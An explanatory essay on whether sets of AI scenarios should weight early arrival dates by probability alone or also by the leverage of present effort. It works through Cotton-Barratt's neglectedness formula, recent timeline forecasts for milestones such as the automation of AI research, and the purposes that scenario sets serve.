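# Should AI scenarios favour early arrival dates? Weighting by probability and by leverage

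## Two rules for choosing the dates of AI scenarios

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop and what might follow for work, security and government. Governments, think tanks and forecasting groups often publish several together as a scenario set, so that readers can compare futures that differ in what happens and when. Most sets are small. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, and *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five, each with two endings.

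A team with room for five scenarios has to decide how many to set in the next few years and how many later. One rule is to match the probabilities, so if AI has a one in five chance of arriving early, one scenario in five should have it arrive early. Another rule gives extra weight to arrival dates for which people acting now have more influence. Those are usually the early dates, so the second rule usually produces more early scenarios than the first.

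The arrival date is the year in which AI first reaches a stated milestone. The milestone has to be named because people often mean different things by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "transformative AI". Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, gives three examples of the threshold he has in mind: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on the essay found it plausible that the ability to take over would come years after the other two. Two people using different milestones could agree about every event and still give arrival dates years apart. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, avoids this problem by using a single milestone, the full automation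 of AI research and development, and comparing worlds in which it comes by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Nobody knows the arrival date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. People in the field call this distribution their timelines. Timelines are short if most of the probability is on early dates and long if most of it is on late ones. Many writers also use "short timelines" for a world in which AI actually arrives early.

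Leverage is the expected good from a unit of present effort, such as a year of research or a million dollars, if AI arrives in a given period. A period can be likely and dangerous but still have low leverage if nothing anyone does now would change how it goes. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have given far more attention to the likelihood of different dates than to their own impact under each.

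### The two formulas

Divide the future into periods, and let p(i) be the probability that AI reaches the milestone in period i. Under probability weighting, the share of scenarios set in that period is

share(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j)

where the sum runs over all the periods that the set covers. Leverage weighting multiplies each probability by L(i), the leverage in that period:

share(i) = p(i) × L(i) / Σ [p(j) × L(j)]

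Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to one. If leverage is the same in every period, it cancels and the second formula becomes the first. Only the ratio of leverage between periods matters, so nobody has to estimate how much good a year of research does in absolute terms.

Suppose full automation of AI research has a 0.2 chance of coming in an early period and a 0.8 chance of coming in a late one. Weighting by probability puts 20% of the scenarios in the early period. Now suppose present effort does three times as much good if arrival is early, so L is 3 for the early period and 1 for the late one. Multiplying each probability by L gives 0.6 and 0.8, so the early share rises to 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%. The late period still has the larger share, and the two would be equal only if L for the early period were 4, because late arrival is four times as likely.

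An early period with probability p gets the same weight as the late period when its leverage is (1 − p) / p times as high. That ratio is 9 when p is 0.1 and about 2.3 when p is 0.3. The early period's share of the total weight under various assumptions, with late leverage fixed at 1, is as follows.

| Early leverage | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
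| 2 | 18% | 33% | 46% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% | 56% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% | 63% |

Someone who accepts a leverage of 3 but halves the early probability from 0.2 to 0.1 ends up at 25%, not far above the 20% that probability weighting alone gave at the start. A lower probability estimate can therefore cancel most of the increase that leverage produces. The factor of three is also a guess. In *Timelines to what?*, an essay about career choice, tlevin (2026) uses the same figure for worlds before 2029 relative to those of 2029 to 2036. The figure comes from survey answers to a slightly different question, and tlevin acknowledges that it may be quite wrong.

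Both formulas also assume diminishing returns. If a fifth scenario about the late period were as useful as the first, the team in the example above should set every scenario late, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. Shares proportional to p × L are best if the benefit from each period grows with the logarithm of its share, because maximising Σ p(i) × L(i) × log share(i), with shares that add up to one, gives the second formula. Some diminishing returns are plausible, since a second story about 2028 repeats much of the first, but the logarithm is used for convenience.

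### What the set is for

Which rule to use depends on what readers will do with the scenarios. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, classifies scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Similarly, some AI scenarios are meant to forecast, some to prepare and some to persuade.

A set of scenarios meant as a forecast should weight its dates by probability. If four in ten scenarios are dated before 2030, readers will infer a 40% chance of arrival before then, which misleads them if the writers believe the chance is 20%. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a "best guess", but a single scenario can mark only one point in a distribution.

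Preparation seems to call for leverage weighting. The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. A scenario is useful to these officials if it improves a decision, and the size of the improvement depends on how likely that future is (p) and how much they can do about it (L). Multiplying the two gives the scenario's weight, p × L.

The Office used neither rule. It describes its scenarios as "not predictions" and says that estimating their likelihood is outside the scope of the work. The 2026 edition keeps the method used for the original set. Staff combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, then removed the incoherent ones to leave a shortlist of 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. All five scenarios in the new edition run to 2030. AI outperforms human experts at virtually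 all cognitive tasks by then in only one of them, but this does not mean that the outcome has a one in five chance.

The choice is harder when a scenario is meant to persuade. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its authors call "a recommendation, not a prediction", sets out a course they want the US and Chinese governments to take. Authors who want readers to act have a reason to favour the periods when action would do most good, which again supports weighting by leverage. But a vivid story set in 2028 also makes 2028 seem likely, so authors who choose early dates for their leverage should also state the probabilities separately.

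One scenario may have all of these purposes. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team wanted a scenario they believed was realistic. He also said that it would help people who agreed with it to prioritise their work, and that a story feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. A date chosen for realism may not suit the other two aims.

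### Kokotajlo's question

The reasoning behind the second rule goes back at least to Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which argues for doing more work on early arrivals than their likelihood alone would justify. On 5 November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, raised the same issue about personal plans in a forum post titled *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (kokotajlod 2020). His own timelines had been shortening and he was rethinking his priorities. He asked what besides probability should tilt a plan towards early or late arrival. His example was neglectedness. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and each person's work may count for more.

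In the discussion he leaned towards weighting short timelines "a bit more than credences alone would suggest", which amounts to leverage weighting with an early L slightly above 1. This was partly because he expected that if AI came early, progress would be slower and more visible, with more warning shots, which are smaller AI failures that alert people before a large one. He argued that if the chance of success is 10% with warning shots and 1% without them, effort probably adds more in the worlds that have them, and it makes sense to plan for those worlds even if one cannot cause a warning shot.

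Some answers favoured early arrival and others late arrival. One reason to favour early arrival was that people worried about AI already had colleagues inside OpenAI and DeepMind, the most likely builders at the time, but might have none inside whatever company or government led the field decades later. Another was that wars and other disasters could wreck long plans before they succeeded, which works like a discount rate on the distant future. One participant doubted the point about colleagues, since a trading firm or social media company might build advanced AI first without anyone outside knowing.

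Other answers favoured later dates. A longer wait allows more kinds of action and gives savings, salaries and communities time to grow. The person who raised the point about money thought it was weak because money was not the bottleneck. Someone else expected to have little influence if AI came within four years, and so gave more weight to arrivals 4 to 25 years away.

According to one reply, safety work might be neglected on very long timelines as well as short ones, and most plentiful in between, because after a long slump in AI people might stop thinking about the risks and dismiss those who had raised them. If so, leverage does not simply fall as the arrival date gets later.

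Nobody in the thread gave a number for the ratio of early to late leverage. Later writers have not agreed on whether to favour early dates. Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on early dates are somewhat stronger, while Forethought finds that the answer depends on the kind of work and resource.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case for giving early dates more than their probability has six premises, each open to a different reply.

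1. AI has an appreciable chance of reaching the milestone early. People who place most of the probability on later dates dispute how large that chance is. Their reply shrinks the early share without removing the tilt: at a probability of 0.05 and an early leverage of 3, the share still rises from 5% to about 14%.

2. A unit of present effort makes more difference to an early arrival. One reason is neglectedness, meaning how little other effort will have gone into the problem by the time people need a solution. The other is nearsightedness: present work fits near conditions better than distant ones, because people can foresee them better. Those who expect safety work to wither during a long slump in AI doubt that neglectedness always favours early dates.

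3. The effort has time to take effect before AI arrives. The objection here is response lag, the time between starting an action and its having an effect. A law that takes four years to pass does nothing for an arrival in two, so leverage in the nearest period may be close to zero.

4. Effort aimed at a late arrival does not multiply in the meantime. People who build research fields and institutions deny this. A researcher trained today may train ten others by 2040, and a unit spent now would then yield many units for the late period.

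5. A good outcome is worth about the same whenever it comes. Forethought disputes this. Suppose the aim is to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. If a world that escapes takeover in 2035 tends to go better afterwards than one that escapes it in 2027, the same reduction in risk is worth more in 2035.

6. Scenarios share the leverage of the work they guide. A scenario dated in a certain period leads its readers to do things that are useful if AI arrives in that period, and so deserves the weight that such work deserves.

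If all six premises hold, early periods should get a larger share of the scenarios than their share of the probability. In the two-period example, they should get more than half of the scenarios only if the leverage ratio is above 4 to 1, and the premises don't establish a ratio that high.

### From effort to scenarios

The sixth premise is an addition to the original argument, which was about research effort and money. Cotton-Barratt, for example, applied it to work on AI safety. The EA Forum topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* applies similar reasoning to risks in general, including climate change and asteroids, and tlevin uses it to decide whether a master's degree is worth the time. A rule for allocating working time does not automatically apply to a set of scenarios, and there are at least three reasons for caution.

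A scenario's date only loosely determines when the work it prompts is done or is useful. A scenario set in 2045 may prompt a reader to found an institute this year, and one set in 2028 may prompt a security measure that is just as useful in 2040. By contrast, an hour of research on a technique for today's AI systems goes only to that technique.

A researcher planning her own week only has to consider her own leverage, but scenarios are written for readers whose leverage differs. Forethought concludes that, for preventing AI takeover, experienced people who can start work at once probably have the most leverage over early arrivals, while funders probably have the most over arrivals nearer 2035. If so, scenarios written for these two groups should have different dates, even if the writers agree on every probability.

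Finally, scenarios change what people believe. A researcher can spend 43% of her time on a possibility she rates at 20% without misleading anyone, but a set of scenarios in the same proportions may lead readers to overestimate that possibility. Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, the public may stop listening to the people who named it. This harm occurs only if AI arrives late, when the same people would still need the public's attention. Early-dated scenarios can therefore reduce the leverage their writers would have had later.

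One argument for the extension is that readers who have never thought through an early arrival stand to learn more from a story about one than from another story about the 2040s. Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early arrival, and thinks it reasonable to focus "somewhat more on short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant". He suspects that professionals already working on AI risk may be focusing on short timelines too much. On that view, extra early scenarios are easier to justify in a set for civil servants than in one for AI safety researchers.

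## How much probability forecasters put on each period

Some well-informed forecasters put most of their probability after the mid-2030s. Others now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research by the end of 2027, and the best-known group among them gave later dates as recently as August 2026. The simplest objection to adding scenarios about early arrival, that AI will probably arrive late, therefore depends on whose forecast a scenario team uses, for which milestone, and how recent it is.

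### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In March 2026 Ord gave 2038 as his median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not. His milestone combines two of the thresholds described earlier, the ability to take over and a doubled rate of technological progress. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives arrival within the first five years a chance of about one in five.

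Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, for two reasons. The first is that experts disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are nearly always wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The second reason is that individual experts are unsure. When Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts had 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries.

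Ord also doubts that anyone can tell how much remains to be done. AI systems keep going from poor to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, but there may be either one or ten more layers of skill to master after the current one.

Accounting for disagreement among experts can raise the probability of early dates as well as late ones. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter thought that deferring more to other experts made little difference, because it moved the median later but also raised the chance of very early arrival. Similarly, a team that widens a narrow forecast centred on 2040 will put more probability on the next few years. Ord's argument can therefore support either more or fewer early scenarios.

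### Mode, median and mean

Ord reports a forecast that Kokotajlo made in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

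The distribution is right-skewed, rising quickly to a peak and then falling slowly. Arrival can't happen in the past, so there are few years before the peak and many after it. Kokotajlo's peak year was 2028, so his total probability by the end of that year came only from 2026, 2027 and 2028, and the first two were each less likely than 2028.

Suppose a forecaster puts a tenth of her probability on each entry in this list of arrival years for an AI milestone: 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2037, 2045, 2070. The mode is 2028 because it appears twice, but she gives only a 30% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030 because half of the entries come by that year. The mean is about 2036. Moving the last entry from 2070 to 2170 would add ten years to the mean and leave the mode and median unchanged. If she thought AI might never reach the milestone, there would be no mean, which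 is one reason forecasters usually report medians.

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 was the authors' mode, or most likely year, at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Because of the skew, whether most of the probability lies "later" can depend on where the line between early and late is drawn. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put 72% on arrival after January 2029 and 63% on arrival before January 2033, so his forecast favours late arrival if the line is at the first date and early arrival if it is at the second. Ord suspects that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. A scenario team should choose the line before it looks at the forecasts. In the comparison below, the line is the end of 2028.

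### Why the tail is long

In the AXRP interview with Filan (episode 50, 2026), Lifland gives a reason to expect slower progress if AI does not arrive soon. The AI Futures Project's model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI system, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. Companies raise it by buying more chips and employing more researchers. Lifland recalls that Anthropic has been roughly tripling its research staff, perhaps more, and he thinks that neither research staff nor investment in chips and chip production can keep growing at the present rate into the 2030s. If AI has not automated a good deal of work within a few years, he expects growth in both to slow.

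A slowdown of this kind skews the range of possible arrival dates late, even if uncertainty about the difficulty of the task is symmetric. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year until the end of 2030 and tenfold every three years after that. The central guess is that the milestone needs four tenfold increases from the end of 2026, which puts arrival at the end of 2030. If it needs only two, AI arrives two years earlier, at the end of 2028, but if it needs six, AI arrives six years later, at the end of 2036. The growth rates are invented, but any slowdown stretches the late side of the range.

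Automation has the opposite effect, because once AI does much of the research, progress can speed up even while hiring slows, a possibility the model allows for. AI may therefore automate research before growth in chips and staff tails off, and so arrive within a few years, or it may take much longer. The resulting distribution has an early peak and a long tail. The tail is very long for superintelligence. Another commenter on Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

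The same reasoning affected a forecast in February 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the measures they could quantify was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for automation, they expected it to come later because growth in computing power and staff would slow. By July, more data had raised their estimate of the pace from about 65% to about 75%.

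Nobody knows when growth in computing power will slow. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Brendan Halstead wrote that he expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had expected the previous December. If he is right, growth in computing power may stay fast for longer, and more of the probability belongs on dates before the tail.

### The shift in November 2026

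In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), everyone in its data who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date, whereas only one person did so in 2025.

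In August Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Both figures were lower than the model's, which he thought too confident. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive sooner, in 2027. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. For AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the group now gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

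Their main evidence was a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

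They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates, because it implied slower growth between May and the new estimate. Simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

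The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on data from one company. The authors also published in a hurry and could not determine why their earlier model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

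All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August, when it decided to forecast development at the fastest technically feasible pace. A scenario team needs the probability without that assumption, because governments or companies may well intervene. If arrival by the end of 2028 has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the figure to use is 45%.

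### Milestones and the late forecasts

Some of the remaining disagreement is about which milestone the dates refer to. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version. She also suspects that many people who worry little about AI combine an early date for AGI with a very late date for AI transforming the physical world. They could accept an early date for automated research and still expect the 2030s to look fairly ordinary. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Leverage depends more on the point of no return because it sets the deadline for useful action, and Ord chose his milestone for a similar reason.

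The most distant arrival dates in this section come from a panel polled in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The milestone is AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. (Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events.) But the superforecasters' median probability that it happens this century was 80%. A typical superforecaster therefore gives about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arrival by 2047, and the date by which she gives a 50% chance is later.

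The date is late partly because the milestone covers every desk job, so a single profession that is hard to automate can delay it. The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Their late date for the broad milestone therefore reflects a belief that AI will take a long time to get from good programming to mastery of all desk work.

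They may be wrong about that distance. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it gives little guidance on how far, because 18 months of progress can't show how long the last few occupations will take to automate.

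The table lists these forecasts. A dagger marks a milestone that no other row uses, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those in other rows.

| Milestone | Forecast | By end of 2028 | 2029–2036 | 2037 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| Same | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% by end of 2027 | not given | not given |
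| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | over 50% by end of 2027 | not given | not given |
| Same | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | under 50% by end of 2027, probably over 50% by end of 2028 | not given | not given |
| Full automation of AI research † | Commenter on Ord's essay, 2026 | about 25% | at least 25% | at most 50% |
| Automated Coder † | Halstead in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 | 20% from then to January 2035 | 20% after January 2035 |
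| Transformative AI † | Ord, March 2026 | about 10% | about 40% | about 50% |
| AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation † | Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | not given | not given | at least 60% |

Full automation of AI research is a similar milestone to a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the commenter's 25% and the November figures probably differ mainly because of evidence that appeared between them. The first two rows are for the same milestone but may rest on different assumptions about slowdowns.

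### Who can rely on the reply

The reply holds for someone who shares Ord's view. With 10% of the probability before 2029, even an early leverage of 3 gives the early period only a quarter of the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave no figure for the next few years on its broad milestone, but anyone who agrees with its dates probably has even less reason to fill a set with early scenarios. Leverage still matters to these people. It raises Ord's early share from 10% to 25%, which in a set of five means slightly more than one early scenario instead of half of one.

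The premise of the reply is false for someone who accepts the November forecasts and expects no slowdown, because most of the probability is already early. Both rules then give most of the scenarios to early dates. If the probability of early arrival is 90%, the two rules nearly agree, since a leverage of 3 raises the early share only to 96%. If it is 65%, the same leverage raises the share to 85%, or one more early scenario in a set of five.

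The choice of rule matters most for forecasts between these positions. With a leverage of 3, weighting by leverage adds the most percentage points to the early share when the early probability is about 37%, raising it to 63%. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 was fairly close to this, at 28%. Weighting by leverage raises it to 54%, which takes the early scenarios from a clear minority to a slight majority.

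Many teams will be in the same position if they follow Ord's advice about disagreement. Suppose a team gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts 10% on early arrival and another who puts 60% on it, both using the same milestone. Its own probability is 35%, and a leverage of 3 would raise the early share to 62%. The team can't choose its dates from the probabilities alone, and has to decide whether present effort counts for more if AI comes early.

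## Why present work may count for more if AI arrives early

The main argument for giving early arrival extra weight is that safety work will be more neglected if AI comes soon. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt turned this argument into a formula and collected estimates of its terms from researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, although most of them thought early arrival much less likely.

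### Problems of unknown difficulty

The formula depends on how much a unit of work helps when nobody knows how hard a problem is. In an essay on such problems, Cotton-Barratt gives each one a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it. The problem stays wholly unsolved until effort reaches D. For some hard tasks, such as giving a laptop to every child, planners could estimate D fairly well. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows D to within a factor of ten.

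A simple way to represent this ignorance is to treat every tenfold range as equally likely to contain D. If x is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y is the most that the problem could plausibly need, the chance of having a solution by the time total effort reaches z is

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance rises by the same amount each time total effort doubles. Differentiating with respect to z gives the contribution of one more unit:

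extra chance per unit = 1 / [z × ln(y/x)]

Suppose D is somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance of falling in each of the four tenfold ranges in that span. After 100 researcher-years, the chance of success is 25%, and one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points. After 1,000, the chance is 50%, and one more adds about 0.011. When ten times as much work has been done, the next researcher-year adds a tenth as much to the chance of success.

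The exact distribution matters little for this result. Cotton-Barratt thinks the natural choice under complete ignorance is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, and it also makes the value of an extra unit of work proportional to 1/z. The rule fails when people know something about D, and both of the following exceptions favour late arrival. If one part of the problem is certain to take 1,000 researcher-years, the rule overstates the value of work when too little time is left to finish that part. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 researcher-years, extra work is unusually valuable in a world that gets near that total.

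### The formula

Cotton-Barratt treats safety for early AI and safety for late AI as two problems, S for "soon" and L for "later". (L does not stand for leverage here.) Writing in 2015, he put the dividing line 20 years ahead. S was the problem of facing roughly human-level general AI by about 2035, and L was the problem of first facing it in the 50 years after that. For either problem X, the terms are:

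- p(X), the probability that X is the problem people face
- m(X), the probability that one extra unit of work done now solves X
- v(X), the expected value of that unit, which comes from its chance of averting an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction
- r(X), the total relevant work, past and future, that will have gone into X by the time people need a solution
- n(X), the usefulness of a unit of work done now compared with one done shortly before AI arrives.

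Extra work on a problem pays off only if people face that problem and the work makes the difference, so

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

By the rule above, m(X) is proportional to 1/r(X). But some present work will turn out to be misdirected, because people can't yet see exactly what they will need. Multiplying by n(X) allows for this:

m(X) = c(X) × n(X) / r(X)

The constant c(X) depends on how widely the possible difficulties are spread. Even if they span six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the two constants differ only by a factor of 2, so Cotton-Barratt treats them as equal and they cancel. Dividing v(S) by v(L) then gives

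v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The last term has the late problem in the numerator because each unit of work counts for less when more total work is done. The product of the last two terms is the ratio of early to late leverage, so the formula is the p × L rule with leverage split into nearsightedness and neglectedness. It assumes that success is worth the same at either date and that work done now doesn't change how much other people do later.

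### The 2015 estimates

Eight researchers estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. Five estimated each of the other two terms without discussing them. The last two columns of the table give v(S)/v(L) when one term takes its lowest or highest estimate and the others stay at their medians.

| Term | Lowest | Median | Highest | v(S)/v(L) at lowest | v(S)/v(L) at highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
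| p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 25.5 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 | 0.46 | 9.9 |

The medians multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 in favour of early arrival. Leverage alone is 15 times as high for the early problem, so the two problems deserve equal effort when p(S)/p(L) is 1/15. If AI is certain to come in one of the two periods, that ratio means a 6% chance of early arrival, while the median estimate of 0.22 means about 18%.

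Neglectedness is the only term that can reverse the result by itself. One respondent thought that the late problem would receive just 1.4 times as much work as the early one, which would make late work about twice as valuable as early work. The lowest estimates of all three terms multiply to about 0.12, which makes late work eight times as valuable, and the highest multiply to about 150, which makes early work 150 times as valuable. These extremes combine answers from different people, so perhaps nobody held either view. Still, Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's might turn a clear preference for early work into one for late work.

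The views of a few colleagues at one institute are weak evidence for any particular number. Cotton-Barratt thinks neither early nor late arrival deserves several orders of magnitude more effort than the other, so an exceptional opportunity to help with either can be better than a typical one to help with the other. He also thinks the models weakly favour more work on early arrival. When he assumed instead that present work attracts future work, late arrival came out ahead by about half.

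The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. If the chance of success rose with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, an extra unit of work would be worth an amount proportional to 1/√r. Ten times as much total work would reduce the value of a unit by a factor of only 3.2, and the advantage of early work would disappear, since 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 is about 1.

Nobody knows how much work the late problem will receive, and Cotton-Barratt points out that we should average 1/r over this uncertainty, not r. Suppose r(S) is 100 units, while r(L) has a 90% chance of being 1,000 and a 10% chance of being 100 because interest in safety collapses during a slump. The average of r(L) is 910, so the early problem seems 9.1 times as neglected. But the average of 1/r(L) is 0.0019, compared with 0.01 for the early problem, so the correct ratio is about 5.3. A small chance that safety work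 collapses therefore removes much of the case for favouring early arrival.

### Neglectedness at today's dates

A scenario team choosing between 2028 and 2035 can't use the 2015 numbers, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" covers both dates. The team must take the ratio of probabilities from current forecasts and make a new estimate of the ratio of total work.

The ratio r(L)/r(S) can be estimated from growth rates. If the total work done so far grows by a fraction g each year, the ratio is (1 + g) raised to the number of years between the two dates. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. Eight years of growth at those rates, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, would multiply total work by between 2.1 and 6. Eighteen years, to the end of 2045, would multiply it by between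 5.6 and 55.

The factor of 3 used in earlier examples corresponds to growth of about 15% a year between 2027 and 2035. At 10% growth, and with no other difference between the dates, early arrival deserves more than half the effort only if its probability is above 32%. At 25% growth, the threshold is 14%.

These rates describe one community, while r includes relevant work by everyone. Forethought expects governments, philanthropists and other institutions to spend more as they become aware of the risk. It also expects AI to improve more slowly near the end if arrival is late, which would leave more time to use human-level AI systems for safety work. Both would make late arrival less neglected and raise the ratio. But a surge of attention in the next two years would raise r(S) and make early arrival less neglected too.

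It is also unclear how people divide their effort between early and late arrival. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt saw reasons why early arrival might get too much work and reasons why it might get too little. People like problems that are close and concrete, which favours early arrival, but they hate looking silly, which discourages work on it. Someone who works for twenty years on a possibility with a 1% chance will usually find that it didn't happen, and in hindsight the chance may seem to have been zero. He thought this fear was probably the stronger influence. In 2026 Ord suspected that AI risk professionals focus too much on early dates, so the balance may have changed, at least within the field. If most safety research already assumes early arrival, r(S) is larger than a growth curve implies. Delaney suggests measuring how the safety community divides its effort between timelines, which would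 help to settle whether it does.

When estimating leverage, it is safer to assume that other people's effort stays the same if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. In an essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt argues that extra resources probably don't change what others contribute in the very short term. Later, they might attract more contributions by showing that an area is worthwhile, or displace some because others see less left to do.

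### What people can foresee

A separate reason to favour early arrival is nearsightedness: we can foresee the circumstances of early arrival more clearly. If full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, Forethought thinks that one of today's leading American companies will very likely develop transformative AI, and that no binding international agreements will cover it. If it comes by 2035, a Chinese company may be ahead, or a government project or new firms may have overtaken today's leaders. For 2045, Forethought thinks the US and China are about equally likely to lead. Researchers can write a safety plan for 2027 around a few known companies and training methods, but a plan for 2045 has to suit developers that may not exist yet.

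Ord had earlier given nearsightedness as a reason to delay work. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn that another risk was more serious, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. At the time, the median expert in a survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

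Ord compares doing the research now with doing it later, which makes sense if there will still be time to do it later. Cotton-Barratt instead compares present work on early arrival with present work on late arrival. Research for a 2045 arrival can wait until conditions are clearer, but research for a 2028 arrival can't wait long. Ord added a note to his essay accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument as another major reason to do some specific research early, in case the risk comes sooner than expected.

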